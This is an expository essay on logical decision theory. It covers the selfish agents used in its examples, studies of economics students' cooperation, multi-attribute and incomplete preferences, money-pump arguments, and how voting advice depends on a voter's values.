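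Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* is a dialogue between an imaginary journalist and an imaginary defender of the theory. When the journalist starts to object that real people aren't perfectly selfish, the defender explains that the examples use a "selfish bastard" because such a person cares about one thing, whereas most people care about money, reputation, other people's welfare and so on. The driver in one example could just as well be a mother who desperately needs the $1,000 for her child's antibiotics, because she also cares about one thing. The defender adds that LDT "certainly doesn't say people ought to be selfish bastards".

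The journalist compares the examples to a physicist who, asked how to bet on horses, begins by treating each horse as a perfect rolling sphere. The defender accepts the comparison and regards the selfish people as a simplification, like the vacuum in which physics students first study cylinders rolling down a slope. The students add air resistance later, and it would be a mistake to conclude from the first exercises that their teacher thinks there is no air.

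In this reply the mother is the driver, but she could also be the traveller. Suppose she wants to survive only because her children need her, and would spend the $1,000 on them. If she values her survival at $1,000,000 for their sake, the figures above stay the same. Under LDT, she pays and gets home. Under CDT, once in town, she would keep the $1,000 for her children, so the driver leaves her in the desert and they lose their mother, even though she isn't selfish.

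Making the characters selfish also lets dollars stand in for utility. The numbers in a game are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other players. If a player feels guilty about taking $3 while her opponent gets nothing, that outcome is worth less to her than $3 would be on its own. Arbital explains in a note to the dialogue that its players are selfish, greedy and without honor so that the dollar amounts will be exactly proportional to everything they like or dislike about an outcome. More realistic people could face a dilemma with the same proportions, but whoever wrote it would first have to work out how much each outcome was worth to them.

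### A dilemma about other people's lives

Readers of the usual Prisoner's Dilemma have to imagine not caring about their accomplice. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls this version "fake" because people can't really pretend to be selfish. They still feel some sympathy for the other prisoner and look for ways to justify cooperating. For such people, cooperating with a cooperator may be better than exploiting one, in which case they aren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

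His replacement makes the player's concern for others the reason to defect. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. The humans can get it only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, an imagined agent that cares about nothing except the number of paperclips in its own universe. It wants the substance to make more of them. Each side has one chance to seize an extra share, but seizing it destroys some of the substance. The two sides will never meet again, and the maximizer feels no pleasure, pain or sense of betrayal. The outcomes are:

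| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the maximizer does, the humans save another billion people by defecting. A human negotiator who defects may be entirely unselfish, and might even give her own life to save the patients. Yet if both sides defect, they save one billion lives and make one paperclip, when they could have saved two billion lives and made two paperclips if both had cooperated.

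These are the numbers from the dollar version, with a billion lives in place of each dollar, so the LDT calculation is the same. If the maximizer's choice is logically linked to the humans' choice and matches it more than 75% of the time, the humans should cooperate, just as selfish players should in the dollar version. If the two choices are independent, the humans should defect.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether such a link would exist. One saw no reason to expect a paperclip maximizer to do whatever humans did. Another suggested that if both sides were perfectly rational and could verify this about each other, their choices would come from equivalent computations. Yudkowsky did not settle the matter in the post. When a reader wrote in agreement that humans should defect, he replied that he hadn't said he would defect.

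Yudkowsky's complaint applies to Arbital's examples as well. A reader who can't really imagine being selfish may approve of paying the driver because it seems fair, which is no reason to accept LDT. The paperclip case avoids this problem, because readers can see why defecting is attractive without suppressing any sympathy. But they also have to imagine a strange agent, another dimension and an invented substance, which makes the case more complicated than the hitchhiker's, where there is only a car and a desert.

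### When the simplification goes wrong

The joke about the spherical horse is less helpful to LDT's defenders than it looks. A sphere is a reasonable model of how something rolls, but it is useless for predicting who wins a race because it leaves out whatever makes one horse faster than another. Whether a selfish traveller is a good model also depends on the question.

If we replace a selfish agent with an unselfish one but keep the utilities and probabilities of the outcomes the same, LDT must make the same recommendation. The mother in the desert and the humans in the paperclip case have motives very different from a miser's, but their problems have the same structure as his, so LDT recommends the same choice.

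The simplification fails when the concerns it leaves out would change the numbers. If each player in the dollar version of the Prisoner's Dilemma values the other's dollars as much as her own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 3. Cooperating is then better by 1 whatever the other player does, so both players should cooperate even under CDT. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the general point that two players who weigh both payoffs equally can never be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because any outcome has the same utility for both. It would therefore be a mistake to tell two such people to defect because selfish players would do so under CDT.

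Selfishness also isn't always the simplest assumption. In problems about copies, a selfish agent may be harder to analyze than one who cares about something outside herself. Two exact copies of a selfish person each want the money for themselves, while two exact copies of a paperclip maximizer in the same universe want the same thing.

### Do people take the examples as advice?

The journalist in Arbital's dialogue is imaginary, so the exchange shows only that the writer expected the objection. Game theory offers better evidence that people misread such examples. In the comments on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game theory teacher whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin says that most texts and lectures correctly explain that payoffs include everything a player cares about, but that students "mostly still hear it the wrong way". Robin would still start beginners on the standard version, because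 they need simple and vivid examples. Yudkowsky thinks the explanation helps about as much as telling a jury to ignore hindsight.

Another commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* complains that some people use the ordinary dilemma to suggest that defecting is better in real life. These remarks make it plausible that people misread LDT in the same way, but they are a few blog comments about a different theory and can't show that the mistake is common.

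Selfish examples might also change people's behavior even if nobody mistakes them for advice. Researchers have tested whether economics teaching has this effect on students, who spend much of their time with models of selfish agents, but the experiments don't cover LDT.

In 1981, Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published one of the first experiments comparing economics students with other people. *How Learning Economics Makes You Antisocial* (Etzioni, 2016) describes the game, in which players divided tokens between a private account and a public fund. Everyone did better if all the tokens went into the fund than if everyone kept them, but a player did best by keeping her own while the others contributed. Economics students contributed less than other participants, but the groups weren't strictly comparable, and one attempt to replicate the result failed.

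*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) tested students with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Economics students defected 60% of the time and other students 39%, according to Mind Hacks' *Does studying economics make you more selfish?* (2013). The researchers controlled for sex, because more men than women study economics and men had acted more selfishly in earlier tests. Etzioni (2015) adds that many more of the economics students justified their choice simply by the rules of the game, rather than by something like fairness.

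The teaching may not have caused this large gap. As Frank and colleagues acknowledge, economists may have been more self-interested to begin with and chosen the subject partly for that reason. John Carter and Michael Irons favored this explanation in 1991, after an experiment in which one player proposed how to split some money and both got nothing if the other player refused. Economics students offered less, but Carter and Irons concluded that economists are "born, not made".

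Others doubted that these games predict behavior outside the laboratory. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, urged readers to watch what economists do and claimed that economics students are substantially more cooperative than others. Frey and Meier (2003) cite this result as evidence that the literature was far less uniform than Frank and colleagues had suggested. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?*, objects that many of the studies rely on self-reports or use the same games that economics students meet in class. A student who has learned that defecting is the "correct" answer may give it in an experiment without behaving differently elsewhere.

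A study of more than 28,000 students in Switzerland looked at actual donations to help students in need. Quartz reports that 62% of economics students gave at least once, compared with 69% of others. Among new students who had not yet attended a lecture, the figures were 71% and 75%, so part of the difference existed before any teaching. The gap was three percentage points smaller among the new students, but we can't simply attribute those three points to the lectures, because the two comparisons cover different students.

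Researchers need to follow the same students over time to separate the effect of teaching from differences in who chooses to study economics. In *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) followed students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in four intermediate microeconomics courses and, for comparison, a large nutrition course. Of the 295 students enrolled, 207 completed a survey at both the start and the end of the semester. In it, they played games for real money and guessed how selfishly others would play. The researchers compared the changes in the two groups, so that a difference already present at the start would not count as an effect of the course.

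The economics students began the semester slightly less generous, but the researchers found no discernible effect of any of the courses on self-interest or beliefs about other people's self-interest. In his own account, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (2024), Girardi suggests that one course may not influence students deeply enough, or that students understand that economics isn't purely about selfishness. He also cautions that no single study can settle the question. Students in an intermediate course have usually taken economics before, so if their first course had made them less generous, that effect would have appeared in this study as a difference that already existed at the start.

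Ifcher and Zarghamee found an effect when they randomly assigned participants to brief economics lessons, so selection could not explain the result. A lesson that included the assumptions of self-interest and strategic thinking made participants behave more like the agents in traditional economic models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ultimatum game (the money-splitting game that Carter and Irons used) and the dictator game. The dictator game is especially informative because one player divides the money and the other has no say, so a player who keeps more can't just have learned better strategy. She may have become more selfish, or the lesson may have suggested to her that the experimenters expected her to keep the money.

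The two newer studies don't contradict each other, since a lesson could affect how people play for an hour without changing them over a semester. Either result would be hard to extend to LDT, because the selfish agents in its examples behave differently from those in economics textbooks. A student who imitated the LDT agent would cooperate with her own copy and pay the driver the $1,000, while one who imitated the textbook agent would do neither.

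## How does it treat someone who cares about several things?

Most people care about more than one thing. Someone may want money, but also want to keep her promises, see her children do well and have time to read. In the dialogue on Arbital, LDT's defender says that cases about such people are "built up from the theory of caring about one thing". Most of this building happens before LDT is applied, when the agent combines her values into one utility for each outcome. LDT then uses that number just as it would use dollars for someone who cares only about money.

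### From several values to one number

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Describe each possible outcome in full, including everything the agent cares about.
2. Score the outcome on each of her values.
3. Combine the scores into a single utility.
4. For each policy, work out how likely each outcome would be if her decision procedure output that policy, and choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

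Only the fourth step is specific to LDT.

A choice of jobs shows how the middle steps work. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) describes three pay packages: $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, $100,000 with 55 days, and $200,000 with 5 days. Suppose each extra dollar matters as much to the worker as the last, and the same is true of vacation days. We can then score salary from 0 (at $100,000) to 1 (at $200,000), and vacation from 0 (at 5 days) to 1 (at 55 days). The first package scores 0.6 on both. The second scores 0 on salary and 1 on vacation, and the third scores 1 on salary and 0 on vacation.

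These scores don't settle the choice, because they don't show how the worker would trade vacation for salary. We can learn that from her choices between gambles. Suppose she can choose either the $200,000 package with 5 days for certain, or a gamble between the best combination ($200,000 and 55 days) and the worst ($100,000 and 5 days). If she finds the two equally good when the chance of the best combination is 55%, salary has a weight of 0.55. The same comparison for the package with 55 days should give 45%, so vacation has a weight of 0.45. The three packages then have utilities of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.55, so she takes the first.

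The weights hold only for these ranges. If the salaries on offer had ranged from $150,000 to $160,000, the same worker would have given salary a weight of about 0.11, even though she cared about money just as much. None of these numbers come from LDT.

### When adding up is a mistake

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions guarantee that each complete outcome has a utility, but not that we can find it with a weighted sum like this one, which scores the agent's values separately and adds the results. The sum also requires additive independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explained in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). This condition requires the agent's preferences between gambles to depend only on her chances of each score on each value, and not on which scores occur together.

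Suppose a father with two sick children faces a choice between two gambles. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both children recover or neither does. In the second, exactly one child recovers, and the coin decides which. Each child has a 50% chance either way, so any weighted sum of the children's chances is the same for both gambles. Yet many fathers would much prefer the second, because it rules out losing both children. How much one child's recovery matters to them depends on whether the other recovers, and no choice of weights can express that.

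A weaker condition, utility independence, may still hold. It requires that the agent's preferences between gambles on one value stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other. If this is true of both values, her utility function has the form

U = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*u*₁*u*₂

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two scores, each from 0 to 1. The number *k*₁ is the utility of doing as well as possible on the first value and as badly as possible on the second, and *k*₂ is the reverse. If they add up to 1, the last term disappears and leaves a weighted sum. For a father who gives a utility of 0.8 to the recovery of either child alone, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1 when both recover. The gamble that saves exactly one child is then worth 0.8, and the gamble that saves both or neither is worth 0.5. When even utility independence fails, the agent has to judge complete outcomes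 directly.

Values can also reinforce each other. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone who has lost everything he owns in a house fire. A charity tosses a coin and puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, it also adds a suit to each box:

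| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit-shop voucher, suit, $1 | Casual voucher, $1 |
| Left box | Casual voucher, suit | Suit-shop voucher |

Both boxes offer a 50% chance of each voucher and a 50% chance of a suit, and the right box has an extra dollar. If he valued each item separately, he would take the right box. But he wants casual clothes for ordinary days together with one suit for the monthly management meeting far more than anything else. Only the left box can contain both, so he should take it.

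LDT can handle this man and the father without any change, because its formula uses the utilities of complete outcomes. When a weighted sum is legitimate, the agent can, as a shortcut, calculate how well each policy does on each value and then add up the results. Otherwise she must combine her scores within each outcome before she averages over outcomes. She should never choose a policy by counting how many values it is best for, because the count ignores how much is at stake for each value.

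### The hitchhiker with several values

The earlier calculation for Parfit's hitchhiker needed only the selfish traveller's life and the $1,000 she would pay the driver in town. To allow for other values, let *L* be how much better it is for her to reach town and keep the money than to die. Let *c* be the net cost of paying, on all her values together, once she is in town. As before, *r* is the probability that the driver reads her correctly, and death counts as zero. Her two policies are worth:

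- Pay in town: *r*(*L* − *c*)
- Refuse in town: (1 − *r*)*L*

Paying is the better policy when *r*(*L* − *c*) > (1 − *r*)*L*, which simplifies to

*c* < (2 − 1/*r*)*L*

If the driver is right 90% of the time, paying is better as long as it costs her less than about 0.89*L*. If he is always right, paying is better as long as it costs her less than *L*, which means she would rather reach town and pay than die.

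Three travellers each have an *L* of $1,000,000 and meet a driver who is right 90% of the time. The first is selfish, so paying costs her $1,000. The second would give the $1,000 to a cause, where it would do good she values at $20,000, and her will leaves the money to the same cause. The third would spend the $1,000 on herself, but she values keeping her word at $5,000, so her net cost of paying is $1,000 − $5,000, or −$4,000.

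| Traveller | Net cost of paying | Value of paying | Value of refusing | In town, under CDT or EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $1,000 | $899,100 | $100,000 | Refuses |
| Gives to a cause | $20,000 | $882,000 | $100,000 | Refuses |
| Values her word | −$4,000 | $903,600 | $100,000 | Pays |

Under LDT, all three pay. The generous traveller gives up more than the selfish one, because her money would have done more good elsewhere. Under the other two theories, only the third would pay once in town, so the driver usually leaves the first two in the desert. The theories therefore disagree only when paying means losing something the traveller values. With these figures, they disagree when the cost is between zero and about $889,000. Above that, she refuses under LDT too.

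A selfless traveller could be above that line. Suppose her daughter needs a $1,000 medicine, which the traveller values at $2,000,000, and will inherit the money if her mother dies. Paying is then worth 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $2,000,000), or −$900,000, and refusing is worth $100,000. Under LDT, the traveller refuses, so she will probably die in the desert and her daughter will get the medicine.

If the daughter could get the money only from her mother in person, she would also lose the medicine if her mother died. Reaching town with the money would now be worth $3,000,000 more than dying. Paying would still cost $2,000,000, but this is less than 0.89 × $3,000,000, so the mother should pay. She loves her daughter just as much in both versions. The policies differ because of what happens to the money if she dies, which is easy to leave out at the first step of the procedure.

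The net cost also doesn't have to be a sum. A traveller who cares about both the cause and her word might put it at $20,000 − $5,000 = $15,000. But if she thinks breaking a promise matters less when the money goes to a good cause, she can't subtract a fixed amount for her word. She has to compare two complete outcomes: one in which she keeps her promise and the cause gets nothing from her, and one in which she breaks it and the cause gets $1,000. The formula still applies once she has made that comparison.

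### Values with no exchange rate

These travellers all know what their values are worth in dollars, but many people don't. The Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) describes what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "hard choices", in which someone prefers each option in some respects but has no settled rate for trading those respects off against each other. Chang's best-known example is choosing whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher.

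A person can lack a preference in such a case without being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, compares this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person who can't choose between them may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. She has a "preferential gap" between the egg and the album, which means she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. An agent with at least one such gap has incomplete preferences.

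Bales and colleagues give a more painful example. Your mother is about to drown in a flood and your father is about to die in an avalanche, and you have time to save only one. The government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, but not to relatives of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, but that hardly means you should save your father. Similarly, someone who can't decide between bowling and a picnic needn't go bowling just because the tram fare to the picnic has risen by ten cents.

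Someone who cares about several things may have no preference between an egg and an album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. No utility function fits these preferences. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the added dollar would make her prefer the egg. If they had different utilities, she would already prefer one of them. Without a utility function, she can't use the formulas of LDT, CDT or EDT to decide what to do.

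Someone with incomplete preferences violates completeness, the first of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so one response is to call her irrational. But von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to drop the condition. Bales and colleagues also argue that completeness is too demanding for anyone with a finite mind, because there are infinitely many possible outcomes and nobody could keep her preferences over all of them consistent. Economists such as Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, treat gaps as an ordinary feature of preferences and propose ways to measure how many a person has, separately for beliefs and tastes.

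Another response is to give the agent a set of utility functions instead of one. She then prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks the first higher. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* provides a foundation for this method. It removes completeness from a standard list of axioms for choice under uncertainty and shows that a set of expected utilities can represent preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms.

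Suppose the worker can say only that salary should have a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The package with $160,000 and 35 days has a utility of 0.6 at every weight, while the utility of each of the other two ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the weight. She therefore has no preference between the first package and either of the others. But she prefers the first package to a coin toss between the other two, which has a utility of 0.5 at every weight. Francis and Gustafsson use the packages to argue that one can sensibly prefer a sure thing to a gamble without preferring it to any of the gamble's prizes.

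Gaps may not matter in the hitchhiker case either. The traveller with a cause may not be able to say whether the good her $1,000 would do is worth $5,000 or $200,000 to her. Paying is still the better policy, because every figure in that range is below $889,000. She lacks a recommendation only if her range includes figures both above and below $889,000.

### Whether to take the dollar

LDT ranks policies, and the outcome of most policies depends on chance. To follow LDT, an agent with preferential gaps must therefore be able to compare gambles whose prizes she can't rank. *Take the Sugar* (Hare 2010) shows that this is harder than it looks.

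Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album. The agent sees someone add a dollar to the right-hand box. Does she have to take that box? The dollar seems a good reason to take it, and she knows of no reason to take the other. But if she could look inside, she would find that she was choosing either between the egg plus a dollar and the album, or between the album plus a dollar and the egg. She would have no preference in either case, so it is odd for her to have one while the boxes are closed.

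Hare leans towards a view he calls prospectism, which implies that she must take the dollar. Under prospectism, a choice is permissible only if some coherent way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences gives it the highest expected utility. If we value the egg at 60, the album at 100 and the dollar at 1, the right box is worth 81 and the left box 80. The right box is worth a dollar more whatever values we choose for the egg and the album, so she may not take the left one.

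Bales and colleagues think she may take either box. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an act if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. The left box passes this test. They compare Hare's case with one in which a single box holds either the egg or the album, and the agent can take it with or without a dollar. In that case the dollar makes the result better wherever the coin has landed, so she must take it. Under prospectism, the two cases are the same because the chances of each prize are the same. Bales and colleagues think a rational agent may treat them differently.

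Bales and colleagues also change the odds. Suppose someone rolls a die and puts the egg in the right box only on a six. Prospectism now permits either box, although in the single-box version she must still take the dollar whatever the odds. They find this mismatch surprising, but it has a fairly simple explanation. The left box now has a five-in-six chance of holding the egg, which gives anyone who might value the egg more than the album a reason to take it that they didn't have with even odds.

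Francis and Gustafsson side with Hare. They object to the idea that the agent may always adopt the attitude she would have if she knew everything. Suppose one bet gives her the egg plus a dollar on heads and only the egg on tails, and another bet does the reverse. She knows she will prefer one of the bets once the coin has landed, but she should be indifferent between them before the toss.

Francis and Gustafsson also give a positive argument. One gamble makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. Another makes you a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar of salary either way. You care about both pay and fulfilment but have no exchange rate between them. Both gambles offer the same prospect of fulfilment, and the second offers slightly better pay, so neither value gives you a reason to prefer the first. This reasoning considers each value separately, which was the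 mistake of the man with the two vouchers. It works here because the extra dollar is worth about as much to a lawyer as to a poet. Their general principle, Stochastic Dominance, avoids the danger by comparing complete outcomes. It requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives her the same chances of better outcomes.

Comparing gambles case by case can also lead to circular preferences. Francis and Gustafsson consider a stronger rule than Competitiveness, on which an agent should prefer a gamble that is never worse than another and sometimes better. They apply it to three gambles with three equally likely cases, which in terms of the egg and the album look like this:

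| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Egg and $1 | Album | Egg |
| Second gamble | Egg | Egg and $1 | Album |
| Third gamble | Album | Egg | Egg and $1 |

In case 1 the first gamble beats the second by a dollar, and in the other two cases the agent has no preference between their prizes. So by the rule, she prefers the first gamble to the second. For the same reason, she prefers the second to the third and the third to the first. Yet all three gambles give her the same chances of the same prizes.

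Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that a more modest rule causes similar trouble. Under this rule, an agent may never prefer one option to another that never does worse. Any otherwise plausible theory that includes the rule will sometimes have her prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, he shows that no decision theory for agents with preferential gaps can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that each look plausible. Every such theory, including any version of LDT, will therefore have some unwelcome result.

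LDT fits better with taking the dollar. Its formula evaluates a policy only by the chances of its outcomes, so two policies that give the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good. Case-by-case comparison is also risky for a one-boxer, because it favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Bales and colleagues avoid this by restricting their principle to cases whose probabilities don't depend on the agent's act. To use the principle, a defender of LDT would also have to require that the probabilities not depend on the output of her decision procedure.

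Prospectism needs no such restriction. Hare allows causal and evidential theorists to use it with their own probabilities, and an LDT agent could presumably do the same.

### Trading down to a worse egg

The usual argument that incomplete preferences are irrational involves a series of trades. An agent owns the egg and knows she can first swap it for the album, and then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. She has no preference between the egg and the album, so she may accept the first swap. Having to pay a dollar doesn't make her prefer the album, so she may accept the second too. She then has the egg and one dollar less, although she could have kept the egg for nothing.

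If she considers whole policies at the start, she has three: keep the egg, swap once and keep the album, or swap twice. Swapping twice leaves her with something she definitely likes less than the egg, so she rules it out. She has no preference between the other two and may pick either. If she picks the album, she declines the second swap when it comes.

An LDT agent who evaluates policies from an earlier standpoint already chooses this way, and she sacrifices less here than in the hitchhiker case. The traveller in town has to hand over $1,000 she would rather keep, while the owner of the album only has to pass up the cheaper egg, which she doesn't prefer to the album.

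Thornley generalizes the point. He argues that, contrary to a common claim in writing on AI safety, no theorems prove that agents who don't maximize expected utility will fall for trades of this sort. He says agents with preferential gaps can protect themselves by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. He claims that this rule makes them immune to every such series of trades and never forces them to act against a preference.

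His proof assumes that the agent foresees the offers, can predict her own later choices, and has no intransitive strict preferences. Suppose she turns down A and then chooses between B and C. The rule could hurt her only if it excluded B for being worse than A and left her with C, which she likes even less than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so she would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A and would not have turned A down.

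In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses trades of this kind to argue that rationality requires following expected utility theory. He has also replied to Thornley that the original egg is no longer available when the agent decides about the second swap, and that she should not care that she could have kept it. At that point, he argues, the cheaper egg is no worse than anything she can still get. His reply relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options the agent still has.

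Supporters of LDT can't easily accept this principle. Under LDT, the hitchhiker pays because of a danger she has already escaped, and anyone who finds that convincing has let unavailable options affect a choice. LDT's supporters therefore have less reason than causal theorists to think that a rational agent must have complete preferences, even though their own formula assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson could fairly reply that this is another reason to reject LDT.

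In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a formal rule for agents with preferential gaps. He was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that such gaps lead agents to choose plans that are worse than others open to them. Under his rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to her when she chooses, and picks any that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proves that an agent who follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and never has to choose against her preferences. For agents who plan backwards from their last choice, the result holds even when the chance of an event depends on what they plan to do after it, as in his sequential version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

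Petersen says the easiest way to avoid such losses is resolute choice, in which the agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if she would later rather not. He notes that people often discuss an informal version of it as "updatelessness". The two ideas are close, but an updateless agent doesn't need to have actually made a plan. She follows the policy she would have chosen earlier, whether or not she ever considered it.

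Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent gives up her incomplete preferences as soon as she picks a plan, because from then on she behaves as if one option were better. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Wentworth's objection matters for Petersen's original goal of designing a machine that doesn't resist being switched off, which depends on how the machine actually behaves. It matters less for whether the agent is rational, since someone who picks law over philosophy and sticks with it needn't believe that law was the better choice.

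None of this amounts to a full version of LDT for incomplete preferences. Soares and Fallenstein remark that decision theory's problems arise for any kind of preferences, but this leaves open how to solve them for an agent whose preferences are incomplete. A natural proposal is to use LDT's probabilities to calculate each policy's expected utility under every utility function in the agent's set, and to permit any policy that is best under at least one of them.

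The proposal would need another rule for choosing among the permitted policies when other people predict or copy the agent. Suppose two copies of an agent each have two permitted policies, and each tosses its own coin to choose between them. Their choices may not match, even though they run the same procedure. If matching matters to them, the procedure has to break the tie the same way for both, for example by always taking the policy that comes first alphabetically.

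## Does its advice on voting depend on what the voter cares about?

Voting is the first example in Arbital's introductions to LDT for economists, philosophers and general readers. It is a good case for separating the theory from the voter's values, because voting takes one person a little time, while any benefits go to a great many people.

Arbital describes a hypothetical election in which Kodos gets 50,833 votes and Kang gets 50,220. One more vote for Kang would not have changed the result. One vote almost never decides a large election, so an economist who uses CDT may conclude that voting isn't worth the trouble, unless it prompts many other people to vote.

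Arbital calls this view odd because it implies that every Kang voter swung the election if Kang wins by 8,001 to 8,000, but that none of them did if Kang wins by 8,003 to 8,000. This oddity is about who deserves credit after the count, whereas a causal theorist has to choose beforehand, when she doesn't know the margin, so she weighs her vote by its small chance of being decisive. That chance remains even though courts tend to settle very close elections, since one vote can make the result close enough to go to court.

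People who think alike about whether to vote will tend to decide alike. An LDT voter treats her choice as settling what their shared reasoning concludes, so she compares the whole group voting with the whole group staying home. By Arbital's test, she should vote if the good their votes would do together outweighs the total burden on the group's members.

### Whose costs count

Arbital's introduction for economists describes 50,000 people who vote the same way for the same reason and swing an election worth a billion dollars. It suggests that they should regard themselves as having produced the billion by paying all 50,000 people's costs of voting. Counting everyone's costs is right for a voter who cares about the other 49,999 people, but a selfish voter should count only her own.

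Logical decision theory (LDT) treats 50,000 votes as depending on a selfish voter's choice, instead of just her own vote. But it doesn't change her utility function, which gives no weight to an hour a stranger spends in line at a polling station.

Whose costs a voter counts can make a large difference. Suppose voting costs each person $20 in time and trouble, and a selfish voter would gain $100 if her candidate won. If she had to count everyone's costs, she would weigh a total of $1,000,000 against a gain of at most $100 and never vote. If she counts only her own, she weighs $20 against the same gain and votes when her group has a good enough chance of swinging the result.

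### Four voters

An example with invented numbers shows how the advice depends on both the decision theory and the voter's values. A city has 1,000,000 people, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of them. Voting costs $20. A single vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. The voter belongs to a group of 50,000 people who favor the same candidate and reason alike about whether to vote, and the group has a 10% chance of deciding the election.

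| Voter | Expected gain from voting | Costs she counts | Does she vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, CDT | $0.0001 | $20 | No |
| Selfish, LDT | $10 | $20 | No |
| Impartial, CDT | $100 | $20 | Yes |
| Impartial, LDT | $10,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |

The selfish voters multiply their own $100 by the chance of success, which is one in a million under CDT and 10% under LDT. The impartial voters multiply the whole city's gain of $100 million by the same chances. Only the impartial LDT voter counts the group's costs, because she cares about the other members and thinks their votes depend on the same reasoning as hers.

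With these numbers, whether the voter votes depends on her values and not on her decision theory. But if the group's chance rises to 30%, the selfish LDT voter expects to gain $30 and votes, though she still gives no weight to how the election affects her neighbors. Her break-even point is 20%. The selfish CDT voter would stay at home unless victory were worth more than $20 million to her personally.

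Fifty thousand votes at one in a million each would give the group a 5% chance of changing the result, so the table's 10% assumes that without the group her side is more likely to lose narrowly than to tie. At 5%, the impartial LDT voter would weigh an expected benefit of $5,000,000 against a cost of $1,000,000. The ratio is five to one, the same as under CDT, because the chance and the cost are both 50,000 times larger for the group. Group reasoning therefore makes little difference to an impartial voter in a simple case like this, but it makes more difference to a selfish voter, whose costs don't grow with the group.

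Most people are neither selfish nor impartial. We can describe them with an altruism weight, the number by which someone multiplies another person's gain before adding it to her own. The weight is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an impartial one. A voter with a weight of 0.01 would give up a dollar if it brought strangers more than $100. Her candidate's victory is worth about $1,000,100 to her, nearly all of it because of what other people gain. Under CDT, her vote is worth about $1, so she stays at home. Under LDT, with the table's 10% chance, she weighs an expected benefit of about $100,010 against a cost of $10,020 and votes.

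The choice of theory matters a great deal for this mildly altruistic voter. A CDT voter in this city votes only if her altruism weight is about 0.2 or more, while a weight of a little more than one in a million is enough for an LDT voter.

### Voting for other people's benefit

The argument in the table's third row predates Arbital's and doesn't use LDT. The statistician Andrew Gelman made it with Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan in 2007. Gelman repeats it in *"Rationality" does not imply "self-interested"* (2009), where he compares a vote to a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance of winning. The prize is a change in national policy that might improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people.

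If the better candidate were worth $50 to each of 300 million people, a vote with this chance of deciding the election would be worth $1,500 to an impartial voter and at most a two-thousandth of a cent to a selfish one. A bigger electorate doesn't weaken the argument much, because doubling the number of voters roughly halves the chance of casting the decisive vote but also doubles the number of people who would benefit.

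The argument requires some confidence about which candidate is better. Gelman notes that voters disagree about this, and many on each side can believe their preference is good for millions of others. They can't all be right. Suppose the impartial CDT voter in the table is only 60% sure that she has picked the better candidate, and the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good. Her expected gain falls from $100 to $20, which only just covers her cost.

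The claim that voting is irrational assumes both CDT and selfishness. Arbital drops the first assumption, and Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan drop the second. Without CDT, a selfish voter still won't find voting worthwhile unless the voters who reason as she does are very influential as a group. If she cares about other people, voting can be worthwhile under CDT, even if nobody else reasons as she does.

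### How voters reason

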